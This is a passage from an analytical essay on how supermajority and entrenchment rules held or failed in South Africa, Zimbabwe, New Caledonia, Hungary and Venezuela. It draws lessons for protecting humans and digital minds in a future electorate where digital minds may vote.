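The text gives the majority some support. The drafters of section 152 had considered the make-up of Parliament, because they temporarily entrenched each province's number of seats in the Assembly. They also fixed the Senate for ten years, so they presumably meant a simple majority to be able to change it afterwards. Schreiner's test would have raised awkward questions about smaller reforms that happened to help the government.

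Still, the majority's decision is hard to reconcile with the November 1952 judgment, when the same court looked past the name "High Court" and saw that Parliament was trying to evade the two-thirds rule. It could have done the same with the name "Senate" in 1956. Roznai describes majorities that repeal an eternity clause before changing what it protects as committing a fraud on the constitution, and that idea fits the Senate Act well.

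Enlarging the court turned out to be unnecessary. Ten of the eleven judges agreed, so any five would have reached the same result by at least four to one. Strijdom could not have known this in advance, and he added the new judges in case Centlivres read the constitution as Schreiner did.

### How long the limit held, and what it lacked

The two-thirds rule protected Coloured voters' place on the common roll for more than 45 years. It kept them there for four years and eight months after Malan's first Act, or just under four years after the Harris judgment. The delay let them vote on that roll in the 1953 election, but that election strengthened the government. In 1958, with Coloured voters on a separate roll, the National Party won 103 of the 156 ordinary seats, one short of two thirds. The rule might therefore have failed within a few more years even without the Senate Act.

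In the introduction to Horrell's survey for 1951–1952, Quintin Whyte, director of the South African Institute of Race Relations, recorded the fear that separate representation was only a step towards ending all Coloured representation in Parliament. Parliament abolished the seats for Black voters' representatives under a 1959 Act and those for Coloured voters' representatives from 1970. It had already reduced the size of the enlarged Senate in 1960 and restored proportional representation for the provincial seats.

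The drafters had entrenched the supermajority requirement but not the membership of the Senate, so a simple majority could enlarge the Senate and gain votes towards the supermajority. Germany has reduced a similar risk for its Constitutional Court by fixing the number of judges in the constitution, but most countries leave the rules on who may vote to ordinary law. If an amendment needs two thirds of the votes in a referendum, adding voters can have the same effect as adding senators. A bloc that is one million votes short can reach the threshold by adding three million voters of its own, and the owner of a copyable mind could add them by making copies, without having to pass a law like the Senate Act.

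South Africa's case also differs from the digital one in who needed protection. The white electorate already held power and used the amendment procedure to exclude others, so the entrenched rule protected the people the majority wanted to remove. Whether excluding digital minds would be a comparable wrong is a separate moral question. An entrenched right to vote could protect digital minds from a human majority that regretted enfranchising them, or humans from a digital majority that wanted them off the roll. In either case, a rule like South Africa's would need members of the stronger group to supply the blocking third. The Cape's Black voters lost that protection when the white parties merged, and its Coloured voters kept it only until the government found a way to outnumber the opposition.

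## Guarantees for groups facing a larger electorate: Zimbabwe and New Caledonia

Unlike the Cape's Black and Coloured voters, who had no part in writing the rule that protected them, White Rhodesians in 1979 and the Kanaks, the indigenous people of New Caledonia, in 1998 negotiated their own protection. Both groups would be minorities in the electorate, but they still had enough power to make a settlement without them very difficult. White Rhodesians obtained reserved seats and a property clause, each protected for a fixed number of years, and the Kanaks obtained a limit on who could vote.

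### The Lancaster House terms

In 1965 the white government of Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence rather than accept Black majority rule. A long guerrilla war followed, and in late 1979 Britain brought the two sides to Lancaster House in London to agree on a constitution. The country became independent as Zimbabwe on 18 April 1980.

The conference report, *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979), states that voters on a White Roll, which also included Coloured and Asian citizens, would elect 20 of the 100 members of the House of Assembly. Most amendments needed 70 votes in the House. The Senate also voted, but could delay an amendment by only 180 days. For seven years, however, Parliament could change the white seats only by a unanimous vote of the House, and for ten years it needed the same unanimity to weaken the Declaration of Rights.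 One member could therefore block either change until the relevant period ended. After that, the twenty white members would need eleven allies to block an amendment.

Twenty seats gave white voters no veto over ordinary laws. The property clause in the Declaration of Rights probably mattered more to white farmers. The state could take land for agricultural settlement only if the owner was under-using it. It had to pay adequate compensation promptly, let the owner send the money abroad, and obtain a court order if the owner objected. The Commercial Farmers' Union of Zimbabwe, which represents landowners, calls this system "willing buyer – willing seller".

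### The end of the white seats

Robert Mugabe's party won 57 of the other 80 seats in 1980 and formed the government. In 1985 white voters gave 15 of their 20 seats to the party of Ian Smith, who had led the breakaway from Britain in 1965. Mugabe was furious, but Smith's vote alone could still have blocked the abolition of the white seats, so the government waited.

The seven years ran out in April 1987, when white people made up less than 2% of the population, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zimbabwe Moves to Limit Whites' Role*. In August the House voted to abolish their reserved seats. Smith's old party accepted that it had lost and abstained, while four white independents helped the government reach the 70 votes it needed, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status* reports. The amendment took effect on 21 September.

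The 20 seats remained until the next election, but the other 80 members chose who would fill them, and Mugabe's party held 68 of those 80. The seats, which had previously limited the majority, now added to it, much as Strijdom's new senators had in South Africa.

This also weakened the property clause, which until April 1990 could still be amended only by a unanimous vote of the House. Mugabe's party absorbed its main Black rival at the end of 1987 and then held almost every seat. In its last years, the guarantee depended on the few members who might object and on the government's willingness to wait until it expired.

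### What happened to the property clause

Parliament passed its first change to the clause in the year the guarantee expired. The list of amendments in *The Constitution of Zimbabwe* (1979) dates that change to 17 April 1991. Later amendments, described in the Supreme Court of Zimbabwe's judgment in *Mike Campbell (Private) Limited v The Minister of National Security* (2008), went much further.

| In force from | Land the state could take for resettlement | Compensation | Role of the courts |
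|---|---|---|---|
| April 1980 | Under-used land | Adequate and prompt | Court order needed if the owner objected |
| April 1991 | Any land reasonably necessary for the purpose | Fair, within a reasonable time | Court order still needed if the owner objected |
| April 2000 | The same | For improvements; for the land itself only if Britain paid | The same |
| September 2005 | Any farmland the government listed | For improvements only | No challenge to the taking, only to the amount paid |

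The 1991 amendment did not lead to mass seizures. White commercial farmers owned almost 40% of the agricultural land around 1990, and by 1999 the state had resettled an estimated 71,000 Black families, according to Maringe.

The seizures began in 2000, after voters rejected a draft constitution backed by Mugabe in a February referendum. The draft would have let the state take farms without paying for the land. After the vote, veterans of the independence war and other government supporters began occupying white-owned farms. With an election due in June, Parliament passed a constitutional amendment with a similar land clause that made Britain liable for compensation, The Independent reported.

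At first, judges ruled for the farmers and ordered the police to remove the occupiers, but the occupations continued. In 2001 the government pushed Chief Justice Anthony Gubbay into early retirement and enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to eight. In December the enlarged court ruled that the land programme was lawful.

Farmers still had the right to object to each acquisition, and the owners or occupiers of at least 157 properties did so between 2000 and 2005. The 2005 amendment ended these cases by transferring the listed farms to the state and barring courts from hearing any challenge. Patrick Chinamasa, the justice minister, said this would stop 5,000 evicted farmers from frustrating redistribution, according to The Independent's *Zimbabwe votes for final steps to seize white farms*.

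Parliament passed the amendment by 103 votes to 29, three more than the required two thirds of its 150 members. Mugabe's party had won 78 of the 120 elected seats that March, two short of two thirds of those seats. The other thirty members were ten traditional chiefs and twenty people who owed their seats to the president, and most of them supported the government. The constitution, which had once reserved seats for a minority, let the president fill enough seats to help his party amend it.

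Under the earlier rules, Mike Campbell, a farmer in the Chegutu district, had twice stopped the government from taking his 1,200-hectare farm. The government withdrew a 1997 notice after he objected, and the High Court set aside a 2001 notice. The government issued a third in 2004. After the 2005 amendment he argued, like the litigants in India's Kesavananda case, that Parliament could not use an amendment to destroy the constitution's essential features. The Supreme Court of Zimbabwe rejected his case on 22 January 2008. The constitution let Parliament amend "any of the provisions", and the judges found no implied exception, although India's judges had found one despite equally broad wording.

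### What the expiry dates achieved

Both Zimbabwean guarantees lasted until their expiry dates. The dates probably helped, because a government that could get what it wanted lawfully in a few years had less reason to break the constitution or pack the courts. South Africa's National Party faced a two-thirds rule with no end date, and within five years it had done both, or something close to both.

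However, the ten years did little to resolve the grievance over land. Because owners could refuse to sell, most of the colonial distribution stayed in place, and the 2000 amendment cited that colonial history as its justification. White Zimbabweans had time to adapt, but many used it to leave, and the white population fell by roughly half in the first seven years. Humans outnumbered by digital minds in every country could not escape by emigrating.

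A permanent clause might not have protected the farmers for longer. The seizures came ten years after the guarantee expired, when Mugabe's hold on power was in danger and the government was ignoring court orders. But a clause requiring unanimity would at least have prevented the government from making the seizures constitutional afterwards, since 29 members voted against the 2005 amendment.

### Who may vote in New Caledonia

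New Caledonia is a French territory in the South Pacific where the indigenous Kanaks make up about two fifths of the population. In 1972, during a nickel boom, the French prime minister Pierre Messmer wrote to a colleague that France could avoid Kanak nationalism in the long run only if people from outside the Pacific became the majority. He recommended encouraging French citizens to move there to create that majority.

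Dozens of people died in fighting between supporters and opponents of independence in New Caledonia in the 1980s. The two sides and the French government made peace in 1988 and signed a longer-term settlement, the Nouméa Accord, on 5 May 1998. It promised a gradual transfer of powers and up to three referendums on independence. It also created a New Caledonian citizenship and restricted the vote for the three provincial assemblies, whose members also make up the territory's Congress. France wrote the accord into its constitution. Amending the constitution takes either a referendum or three fifths of the votes in a joint sitting of both houses of parliament.

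French citizens who had recently moved to New Caledonia could vote in municipal and national elections, but they needed ten years' residence to vote for the provincial assemblies. The accord's signatories disagreed about whether people who arrived after 1998 could ever qualify. France's Constitutional Council held in 1999 that they could join the roll after ten years' residence. Independence parties insisted that the accord had closed the roll to everyone who arrived after the November 1998 referendum approving it. In 2007 France amended its constitution to adopt the independence parties' reading, so later arrivals could not qualify however long they stayed. Children could generally join at eighteen only through a parent who qualified.

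### Py v. France

The European Court of Human Rights examined the ten-year rule before France froze the roll. Bruno Py, a law lecturer from mainland France, took a post in Nouméa, the capital, in 1995. He could not register for the 1999 provincial elections because he had not lived in the territory for ten years, although his job required him to live there.

In *Case of Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that a ten-year residence requirement for voting in elections to New Caledonia's Congress did not violate the right to free elections, but France came close to losing. The court held that the right applied because Congress helps make New Caledonia's laws. It accepted that France could legitimately stop recent arrivals without strong ties from swinging local elections. But it wrote that ten years "might appear disproportionate", since that equalled two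 full terms of Congress and Py had to obey laws that could carry long prison sentences. In an earlier case from a multilingual region of northern Italy, the residence requirement had been only four years.

France won because Article 56 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. Lawyers call this article the colonial clause, as Kappé notes, but here it protected a colonised people. The judges found such a requirement in New Caledonia because the ten-year rule had helped to end a bloody conflict and was part of a transition towards self-determination. They called the system "incomplete and provisional". They also relied on the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which in 2002 had approved restricted electorates for the independence referendums, on condition that France used them only for votes that were part of self-determination.

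A European state could not use Article 56 to defend a similar rule on its own mainland. If the Convention's right to free elections extended to digital citizens, *Py* would therefore be a poor precedent for making them wait ten years to vote.

The judgment did not settle whether a permanently closed roll would be lawful. A group campaigning for newcomers' right to vote warned RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the court had left open the possibility of freezing the electorate.

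### The 2024 bill and what replaced it

The French government told the court that the restrictions had excluded 7.5% of the electorate in 1998 and 1999. By 2023 they excluded nearly a fifth. By then, voters had also rejected independence in all three referendums. The margin shrank between 2018 and 2020, and most independence supporters boycotted the 2021 vote. President Emmanuel Macron's government concluded that the transition was over and that a rule justified as temporary should end with it. Independence parties answered that the accord applied until the two sides agreed on a replacement.

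In 2024 the government proposed a constitutional amendment to admit people born in the territory and anyone who had lived there for ten years. This would have added about 25,000 voters. The Senate approved it in April. Riots broke out in and around Nouméa on 13 May, as the National Assembly debated the bill. The Assembly passed it the following night by 351 votes to 153. The government declared a state of emergency and sent in troops. Fourteen people died in the unrest, and the damage exceeded €2 billion.

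The amendment still needed a three-fifths majority in a joint sitting of parliament. The majorities in both houses suggest it would have passed, but Macron suspended it in June, and Michel Barnier, his new prime minister, abandoned it on 1 October. The government retreated because of the violence and Macron's decision to call a snap parliamentary election, and the extra vote required by the amendment procedure gave it time to do so.

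Negotiators tried again in July 2025 at Bougival, near Paris. Their agreement would have created a State of New Caledonia within France, with its own nationality, and opened the provincial roll to people born there and to long-term residents. Delegates of the main independence alliance, the FLNKS, signed it, but the alliance rejected it in August. In September, the Constitutional Council upheld the frozen roll, and the campaigners who had challenged it said they would go to the European Court of Human Rights, according to RNZ (2025).

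Meanwhile, France kept postponing the provincial elections, and representatives elected for five years served for seven. In May 2026 Parliament admitted people born in New Caledonia to the roll, but not residents born elsewhere. The Constitutional Council approved the change on 28 May, and 10,575 people gained the right to vote, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). Lowy Institute's *France tries again to rewrite New Caledonia's voter rolls* called the change rushed and warned that it was deepening political divisions. The 2007 amendment had frozen the roll in the constitution, but Parliament reopened part of it through an organic law, which ranks below the constitution and does not need a three-fifths vote in a joint sitting.

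The elections took place on 28 June without a repeat of 2024. Talks on the territory's future have since stalled. According to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026), Naïma Moutchou, the overseas minister, said in late November that she respected the local parties' choice not to resume them before Macron's term ends in 2027, though she mentioned possible changes to the organic law. Most residents who arrived after 1998 still cannot vote in provincial elections.

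### Reserved seats compared with a closed roll

Reserved seats let everyone vote but fix how much some votes count. In Zimbabwe they gave a shrinking minority a fifth of the House, enough to be heard and, for a few years, to block certain amendments, but the majority still governed. A closed roll limits who can vote, so it can affect who forms the government. Independence parties won 26 of the 54 seats in New Caledonia's Congress in 2019, and in 2021 one of their politicians became head of the territory's government for the first time in nearly forty years. This would have been harder if the 25,000 recent arrivals kept off the roll had been able to vote.

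This makes a closed roll the only measure considered so far that limits the electorate's growth before newcomers can win a simple majority. It also does the most harm to the people it excludes, who must obey laws made by an assembly they cannot vote for.

New Caledonia uses both weighted seats and a closed electoral roll. Its Northern and Loyalty Islands provinces, where most people are Kanak, send 22 of the 54 members to Congress. They have 41% of the seats with 34% of the 192,584 voters on the June 2026 roll, based on the provincial breakdown in Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026). The weighting has caused less violence than the closed roll, perhaps because it reduces southern voters' influence without excluding anyone from voting.

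Both kinds of protection become harder to defend as the protected group's share of the population shrinks. Zimbabwe's twenty reserved seats looked worse in 1987, when they represented less than 2% of the population, than they had in 1980. New Caledonia's restricted roll looked worse as the share of resident voters it excluded rose from one in thirteen to one in five over about 25 years. A digital population that doubled every few months could cause the same change in weeks, and a roll closed at the start would soon exclude most of the people living under the law.

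The two protections also have different weaknesses. Members who hold reserved seats can vote to give them up, as four white members did in Zimbabwe. A closed roll depends on how officials and judges decide who qualifies. New Caledonia admits children of qualifying voters, for example, so a similar rule for digital minds would have to specify whether a copy counts as a child.

### What outside guarantors contributed

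An outside guarantor is a state or international body that backs a promise between two groups. Britain wrote Zimbabwe's constitution and helped pay for land purchases in the 1980s, which gave the new government some reason to honour the terms, but Britain kept no legal power to enforce them after independence. In November 1997 Clare Short, the British development minister, wrote that Britain had no special responsibility for the cost of buying land. Mugabe treated the letter as breaking a promise, and the 2000 amendment used Britain's refusal to pay as a ground for paying the farmers nothing for their land.

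Campbell also turned to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional organisation to which Zimbabwe belongs. In *Campbell v. Zimbabwe*, decided on 28 November 2008, the judges reasoned that a state cannot use its own constitution to escape a treaty. They rejected the amendment, which no Zimbabwean court would overturn, and ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them by race and failed to pay fair compensation.

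The ruling did not save the farms. *Mike Campbell and Others v. Republic of Zimbabwe*, from the human rights network ESCR-Net, records that Zimbabwe's High Court refused to enforce it. The region's heads of government suspended the tribunal in 2010, and in 2014 they adopted a new protocol that would stop individuals from bringing cases. *SADC Tribunal Still Closed* (Freeth, 2025), by one of the farmers, reported that the tribunal had not reopened. South African courts did let the farmers pursue Zimbabwean state property in South Africa to recover their legal costs, because that property was outside Mugabe's control.

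France had far more power over New Caledonia than Britain had over Zimbabwe. It controlled the police, paid much of the budget and could entrench the closed roll in a constitution that no local majority could amend. That protected the Kanaks from New Caledonia's other voters but left them dependent on a parliament in Paris where they have almost no votes. In 2024 that parliament tried to change the terms against their will. The European and UN bodies had permitted the restrictions without requiring France to keep them, so the Kanaks could not ask either body to enforce the closed roll.

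Britain lacked the power to keep its promise, while France could withdraw the one it had made. A guarantor for humans in a country with a digital majority would need an army, a court or money that the majority could not take over. Its own electorate would also have to be one without a digital majority. Such a guarantor would be hard to find if many countries enfranchised digital minds at about the same time.

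## Hungary: a two-thirds majority rewrites the constitution

Most countries have neither reserved seats nor an outside guarantor, and rely on a supermajority rule to protect minorities. This protection depends on no party winning a supermajority alone. In each of Hungary's last five elections, a single party has won two thirds of the seats. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, did so in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. Its opponents did so in April 2026 and have begun to dismantle it.

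### How half the votes became two thirds of the seats

Two thirds of the members of Hungary's single-chamber parliament can amend the constitution without a referendum or a second vote after an election. How well this rule protects the constitution therefore depends on how hard it is to win two thirds of the seats.

In April 2010 Fidesz and a small Christian Democratic ally won 52.7% of the party-list vote and 263 of the 386 seats, five more than a two-thirds majority required. Hungarians cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list. Support for the governing Socialists had collapsed and the rest of the opposition was divided, so Fidesz won 173 of the 176 constituencies. It won only 43% of the list seats, because the system gave parties some credit for the votes of their losing candidates.

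Fidesz then changed the electoral law. It abolished the second round of voting in the constituencies, so a candidate could win with less than half the vote, as the legal scholar Beáta Bakó explains in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026). It also let winning candidates pass their surplus votes to their party's list. Pál Sonnevend writes in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Repair!* (2026) that Fidesz would not have reached a two-thirds majority in 2014, 2018 or 2022 without this "winner compensation".

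| Election | Winner | Share of list votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

The new rules favoured whichever party came first, and in 2026 that was Tisza, a centre-right party led by former Fidesz member Péter Magyar. Tisza won 96 of the 106 constituencies but only 45 of the 93 list seats, according to D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026). If Hungary had divided all 199 seats among the three parties in parliament in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have won about 109, which is 24 short of two thirds.

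A digital electorate could therefore reach an amending majority in a country like Hungary with about half the votes, and would not need to double in size again after winning an ordinary majority. It would fall short if all its members registered at a few data centres, because they would win those constituencies by huge margins and lose the rest. But digital voters who could register anywhere might spread themselves as evenly as Fidesz's supporters.

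### The four-fifths rule

The constitution that Fidesz inherited dated from 1949 in name but from 1989 in substance. Hungary's communist government and its opponents had negotiated amendments to most of the text, which turned it into a democratic constitution. In 1994 a coalition of Socialists and Liberals won 72% of the seats, also with little more than half the votes. It wanted a permanent constitution but did not want to write one alone. In 1995 it added a rule that parliament needed a four-fifths majority to set the procedure for drafting a new constitution. The coalition tried to involve some of the opposition, but its attempt failed, as Halmai (2019) recounts in *Transitional Constitutional Unamendability?*

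Two thirds of parliament could amend any article of the constitution, including the four-fifths rule. Fidesz and its ally repealed the rule in July 2010, less than three months after the election. If repeal had also required four fifths, they would have needed 309 votes and fallen 46 short. Even then, they could have rewritten the old constitution one article at a time, as the negotiators of 1989 had done.

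### Limits on the Constitutional Court

Also in July 2010, parliament imposed a 98% tax on severance payments and bonuses above two million forints, then about $9,000, for people leaving public employment. The government wanted to recover money that its predecessor had allegedly paid to loyal officials, but the tax also applied to teachers and doctors who left after decades of service. It also covered payments from the previous year. The Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the tax in October.

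On the day of the ruling, the government proposed constitutional amendments to permit some retroactive laws and to stop the Court from reviewing most tax and budget laws. The judges could still annul such laws for violating a few rights that taxes seldom affect, such as the right to life and freedom of religion. Parliament adopted the amendments and passed the tax again, now reaching back five years. In May 2011 the judges annulled it a second time for violating human dignity, one of the rights they could still enforce. But that July they refused to review the content of the amendments, saying they could review only the procedure used to adopt them.

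Meanwhile, Fidesz was changing the Court's membership. Before 2010 a candidate needed the support of most parties in parliament to be nominated, which gave the opposition a say. Fidesz changed the nominating committee so that parties were represented in proportion to their seats in parliament, and in 2011 it enlarged the Court from eleven judges to fifteen. The new judges joined that September.

### The Fundamental Law and the Fourth Amendment

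On 18 April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44. All the votes in favour came from the governing side. It took effect on 1 January 2012 without a referendum. A supplementary act lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed about 274 of them, including 20 of the 80 judges on the Supreme Court.

In December 2012 the Constitutional Court annulled large parts of that act. Parliament had called its provisions "transitional" and claimed they had constitutional rank, but the judges found that many were meant to be permanent. They also suggested they might examine the substance of amendments in future.

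Parliament responded on 11 March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which wrote many of the annulled rules into the constitution itself. The amendment also stripped the Court's pre-2012 decisions of legal force and allowed the Court to review amendments only on procedural grounds. By then Fidesz had chosen more than half the judges without the opposition's consent, and in May the Court accepted the amendment.

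### Whether an eternity clause would have made a difference

The 1989 constitution had no eternity clause. Its drafters relied on large majorities instead, and the early Constitutional Court, although activist, never developed implied limits on amendment like India's. Supporters of eternity clauses can argue that Fidesz used this gap. In July 2011 most of the judges had still been chosen under the old nomination rules, and with a text like Germany's Article 79(3) they might have annulled the amendments that restricted their powers. Some observers hoped the Court would do this even without a clause, but Suteu (2024), in *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, notes that they were soon disappointed.

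Halmai once expected eternity clauses to prevent abuses by majorities, but changed his mind after watching Hungary. He argues that a clause would not have stopped Fidesz from passing its own rules as amendments or as a new constitution, because such clauses work only where politicians accept a court's authority to enforce them. He adds that Poland's governing party did similar damage after 2015 without the majority needed to amend the constitution, by passing unconstitutional laws that a packed court let stand.

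The order of events supports Halmai. Fidesz took control of nominations before the Court first ruled against it, so an annulment in July 2011 would have delayed the government by perhaps two months, until the new judges arrived. India's judges also gained time, but voters there then removed the government that was threatening the judges, while Hungarian voters re-elected Fidesz in 2014. An eternity clause would have made the breach more obvious, which might have mattered abroad, but it would probably not have saved the old constitution.

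### Cardinal laws

A cardinal law is a statute that parliament can change only with the votes of two thirds of the members present. Negotiators introduced such laws in 1989, under another name, so that governments would have to consult their opponents on important institutions and rights. Fidesz extended the requirement to ordinary policy, including pensions, some taxes and, later, migration. According to Sonnevend, the Fundamental Law required cardinal laws in 38 areas.

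A two-thirds majority that writes its policies into cardinal laws restricts a successor with a smaller majority, while remaining free to change those laws itself. In 2011 Orbán told an Austrian newspaper that he wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments on economic policy. Fidesz also gave allies long terms in offices that could obstruct a new government, including twelve years for constitutional judges and nine for the chief prosecutor.

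Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015, and was then briefly restrained by the amendment rule it had written. In November 2016 an amendment against EU quotas for asylum seekers failed by two votes. Fidesz regained two thirds in April 2018, and parliament passed a revised version that June, so the rule delayed the amendment by nineteen months. The opposition could not repeal anything in those years either.

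Before the 2022 election, the opposition parties hoped to win a simple majority, and Hungarian lawyers debated what a new government could do with one. In Kipp's (2026) interview *Constitutional Enthusiasm in Hungary*, Halmai recalls three proposals. András Jakab thought the government should change only what a simple majority could change and try to win two thirds at the next election. Imre Vörös, a former constitutional judge, thought parliament could ignore the Fundamental Law altogether, which amounts to claiming constituent power with a simple majority. Halmai and Andrew Arato proposed a new constituent assembly, with limited and temporary departures from the rule of law. Fidesz won again, so the opposition never had to choose among the proposals.

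### The 2026 election and the first two amendments

On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 3.4 million list votes to Fidesz's 2.5 million, on a record turnout of almost 80%, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Orbán quickly conceded, and Magyar took office on 12 May. Uitz's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* (2026) contrasts Magyar's position with that of Donald Tusk, who became Poland's prime minister in 2023 without an amending majority and was still working around presidential vetoes in 2026.

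Parliament passed the Sixteenth Amendment in June. It limits prime ministers to eight years in office and counts past terms, so Orbán cannot return to the post. On 13 July parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, three lawyers at a Hungarian human rights group, list its main provisions in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026). Among other things, the amendment:

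- ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had elected in 2024;
- restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen from 1 September;
- restored the Court's power to review tax and budget laws;
- reduced the number of subjects that require a two-thirds majority;
- barred anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again.

Sulyok refused to resign and called his removal unconstitutional. Samanyolu Haber's *Macaristan 16 yıllık baskıcı rejimi tasfiye ediyor* (2026) notes that he could ask the Constitutional Court to review only the procedure. Fidesz had abolished any wider review in 2013.

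The Irish Times' *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president* (2026) reported that Sulyok was out of office by early August and that parliament elected András Baka to succeed him on 11 August. Baka had headed the Supreme Court until Fidesz ended his term early by renaming the court in the Fundamental Law. Parliament removed Sulyok in much the same way, by constitutional amendment. Halmai defends such measures as exceptional steps towards restoring the rule of law, provided that the new office-holders are independent of the government.

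Fazekas and colleagues, who are also critics of Orbán, accept that Sulyok's removal could be justified, but object that the government allowed only five days for public comment and barely explained its reasons. They consider the twelve-year limit the worst provision, because it will exclude far more opposition members than Tisza members at the next election. Gergely Gulyás resigned as leader of Fidesz's deputies because he could not stand again, according to *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (Spike, 2026).

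The changes to the Court are milder than Fidesz's were. Before the amendment, Fidesz had chosen eleven of the fifteen judges alone and the other four with opposition consent. Sonnevend had recommended the age limit in May because it would let the new parliament fill four seats while leaving the other eleven judges in place. Fazekas and colleagues wanted to remove every judge Fidesz had chosen alone, since age has nothing to do with how a judge was elected.

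### Entrenchment after a change of majority

Fidesz's entrenchment lasted fifteen years, mostly because Fidesz kept winning elections, and gave way two months after Magyar took office. Cardinal laws and loyal officials would have mattered most if the opposition had won narrowly, as it had hoped to do in 2022. They did little against a party that had won 141 seats with the help of Fidesz's own electoral law.

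This means entrenchment protects a party poorly against a large defeat, though it can work against a small one. Humans who wrote their policies into cardinal laws before giving digital minds the vote would face the same problem, and they would be less likely to recover from a large defeat. Tisza won because many Hungarians changed their minds about Fidesz, but copies of a digital mind with identical motives might never change theirs.

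Hungary's next constitution could make this kind of victory harder, which Tisza said in July it wanted to do, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). Charter 97's *В Венгрии начали работу над проектом новой конституции* (2026) reports that in early December Magyar invited all parties and citizens to help draft the new constitution and opened a bill on the drafting procedure to comment until 15 January. The bill would create a forty-member body with seats for the opposition, universities and civil society. But the body would have no decision-making power, and the government would write the final text, according to Gábor's *Így készül az új alkotmány* (2026).

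Bakó would abolish most cardinal laws and elect parliament more proportionally, so that even ordinary laws would usually need the support of several parties. She suggests requiring a higher threshold, a referendum or a separate assembly for constitutional amendments. If the electoral system does not change, she would also raise the majority needed to change the rules on the Constitutional Court, perhaps to four fifths. Sonnevend warns that a rule requiring opposition consent for new judges could let Fidesz block appointments.

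Proportional representation would have kept every election winner since 2010 below two thirds of the seats, but it would delay a growing digital bloc only for the time the bloc takes to double once more.

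## Venezuela, El Salvador and Mexico: going round the limits, and the speed of change

Fidesz could rewrite Hungary's constitution because it had won the two-thirds majority required to amend it. Hugo Chávez had no such majority when he became president of Venezuela in February 1999, because his opponents controlled Congress. He still got a new constitution that year through a constituent assembly, a body that voters elect to write a constitution.

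### Venezuela's assembly of 1999

Venezuela's 1961 constitution allowed changes by amendment or by "general reform". Both required the consent of Congress, and neither provided for a constituent assembly. Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992, had promised voters an assembly during his campaign. Landau (2018) argues in *The Trouble with Constituent Power in Latin America* that Chávez avoided the general reform because Congress could have blocked it.

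Before Chávez took office, civil society groups asked the Supreme Court whether the constitution had to be amended before a constituent assembly could be called. In two rulings on 19 January 1999, the Court discussed constituent power at length and accepted that the government could consult voters about calling an assembly. But it never answered the groups' question, according to *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution Making Process as an Instrument* by Brewer-Carías, a constitutional lawyer who sat in the assembly and campaigned against its draft constitution. Chávez took the rulings as permission. Brookings' *Hugo Chavez's constitutional legacy* reports that he ordered a referendum within hours of his swearing-in on 2 February.

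Chávez's decree asked voters to let him alone decide how to elect the assembly, what it would do and how long it would sit. The Court ruled that voters had to approve those rules themselves, and that the 1961 constitution would bind the assembly while it worked.

The referendum took place on 25 April. More than four fifths of voters voted yes, but turnout was only about 38%. The approved rules created 104 seats for the states and the capital, 24 national seats and three for indigenous peoples. Within a state, each voter could choose as many candidates as there were seats, so a disciplined majority could win every seat. Each voter had ten votes for the national seats. Chávez named twenty candidates and asked voters in the east to choose ten of them and voters in the west to choose the other ten.

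On 25 July his candidates won 65.8% of the votes and 123 of the 131 seats, or 94%. The three indigenous members also supported him, which left five opponents. A proportional system would have given his candidates about 86 seats. The gap between vote share and seat share was 28 percentage points, compared with 15 for Fidesz in 2010.

In August the assembly declared that it held original constituent power, which the Court had said it would not have. It shut down Congress and the state legislatures, suspended municipal elections, and set up a commission to intervene in the judiciary. On 14 October the Court gave way and ruled that the assembly stood above the 1961 constitution. Brewer-Carías writes that with this ruling the judges "decided [their] own death sentence". About two months later the assembly replaced almost all of them.

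The assembly spent 22 days debating its draft. On 15 December, 71.8% of voters approved the new constitution on a turnout of 44%, so about three in ten registered voters voted for it.

### Whether Congress deserved a say

In I-CONnect's *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective*, the legal scholar Joshua Braver defends the use of constituent assemblies in Latin America. He argues that citizens saw their congresses as corrupt tools of entrenched interests, such as Venezuela's oil barons, and that only an elected assembly had the legitimacy to write a constitution. The old constitutions did not provide for such an assembly, so reformers could only call one illegally. Venezuela's election results partly support his argument. The two parties that had dominated the country for decades won 93% of the vote in 1988 but only 11% in the presidential election of December 1998.

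Landau accepts the argument for Colombia in 1991, where the supreme court had ruled out even an amendment that would have allowed an assembly. Venezuela had a lawful procedure, but Chávez chose not to use it. He bypassed a Congress that Venezuelans had elected only weeks before they elected him, so it had about as good a claim to speak for them as he did. He acted before finding out whether it would cooperate, though it might well have refused.

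The usual advice to countries writing a constitution is to elect a special assembly and involve the public as much as possible. In *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong*, Landau (2013) warns that this can make the worst outcomes more likely. He prefers a clause that allows the constitution to be replaced but forces the government to negotiate first. Bolivia added such a clause before writing its 2009 constitution. Politicians bent and sometimes broke the rules, but Landau thinks the rules probably stopped President Evo Morales from writing the text alone.

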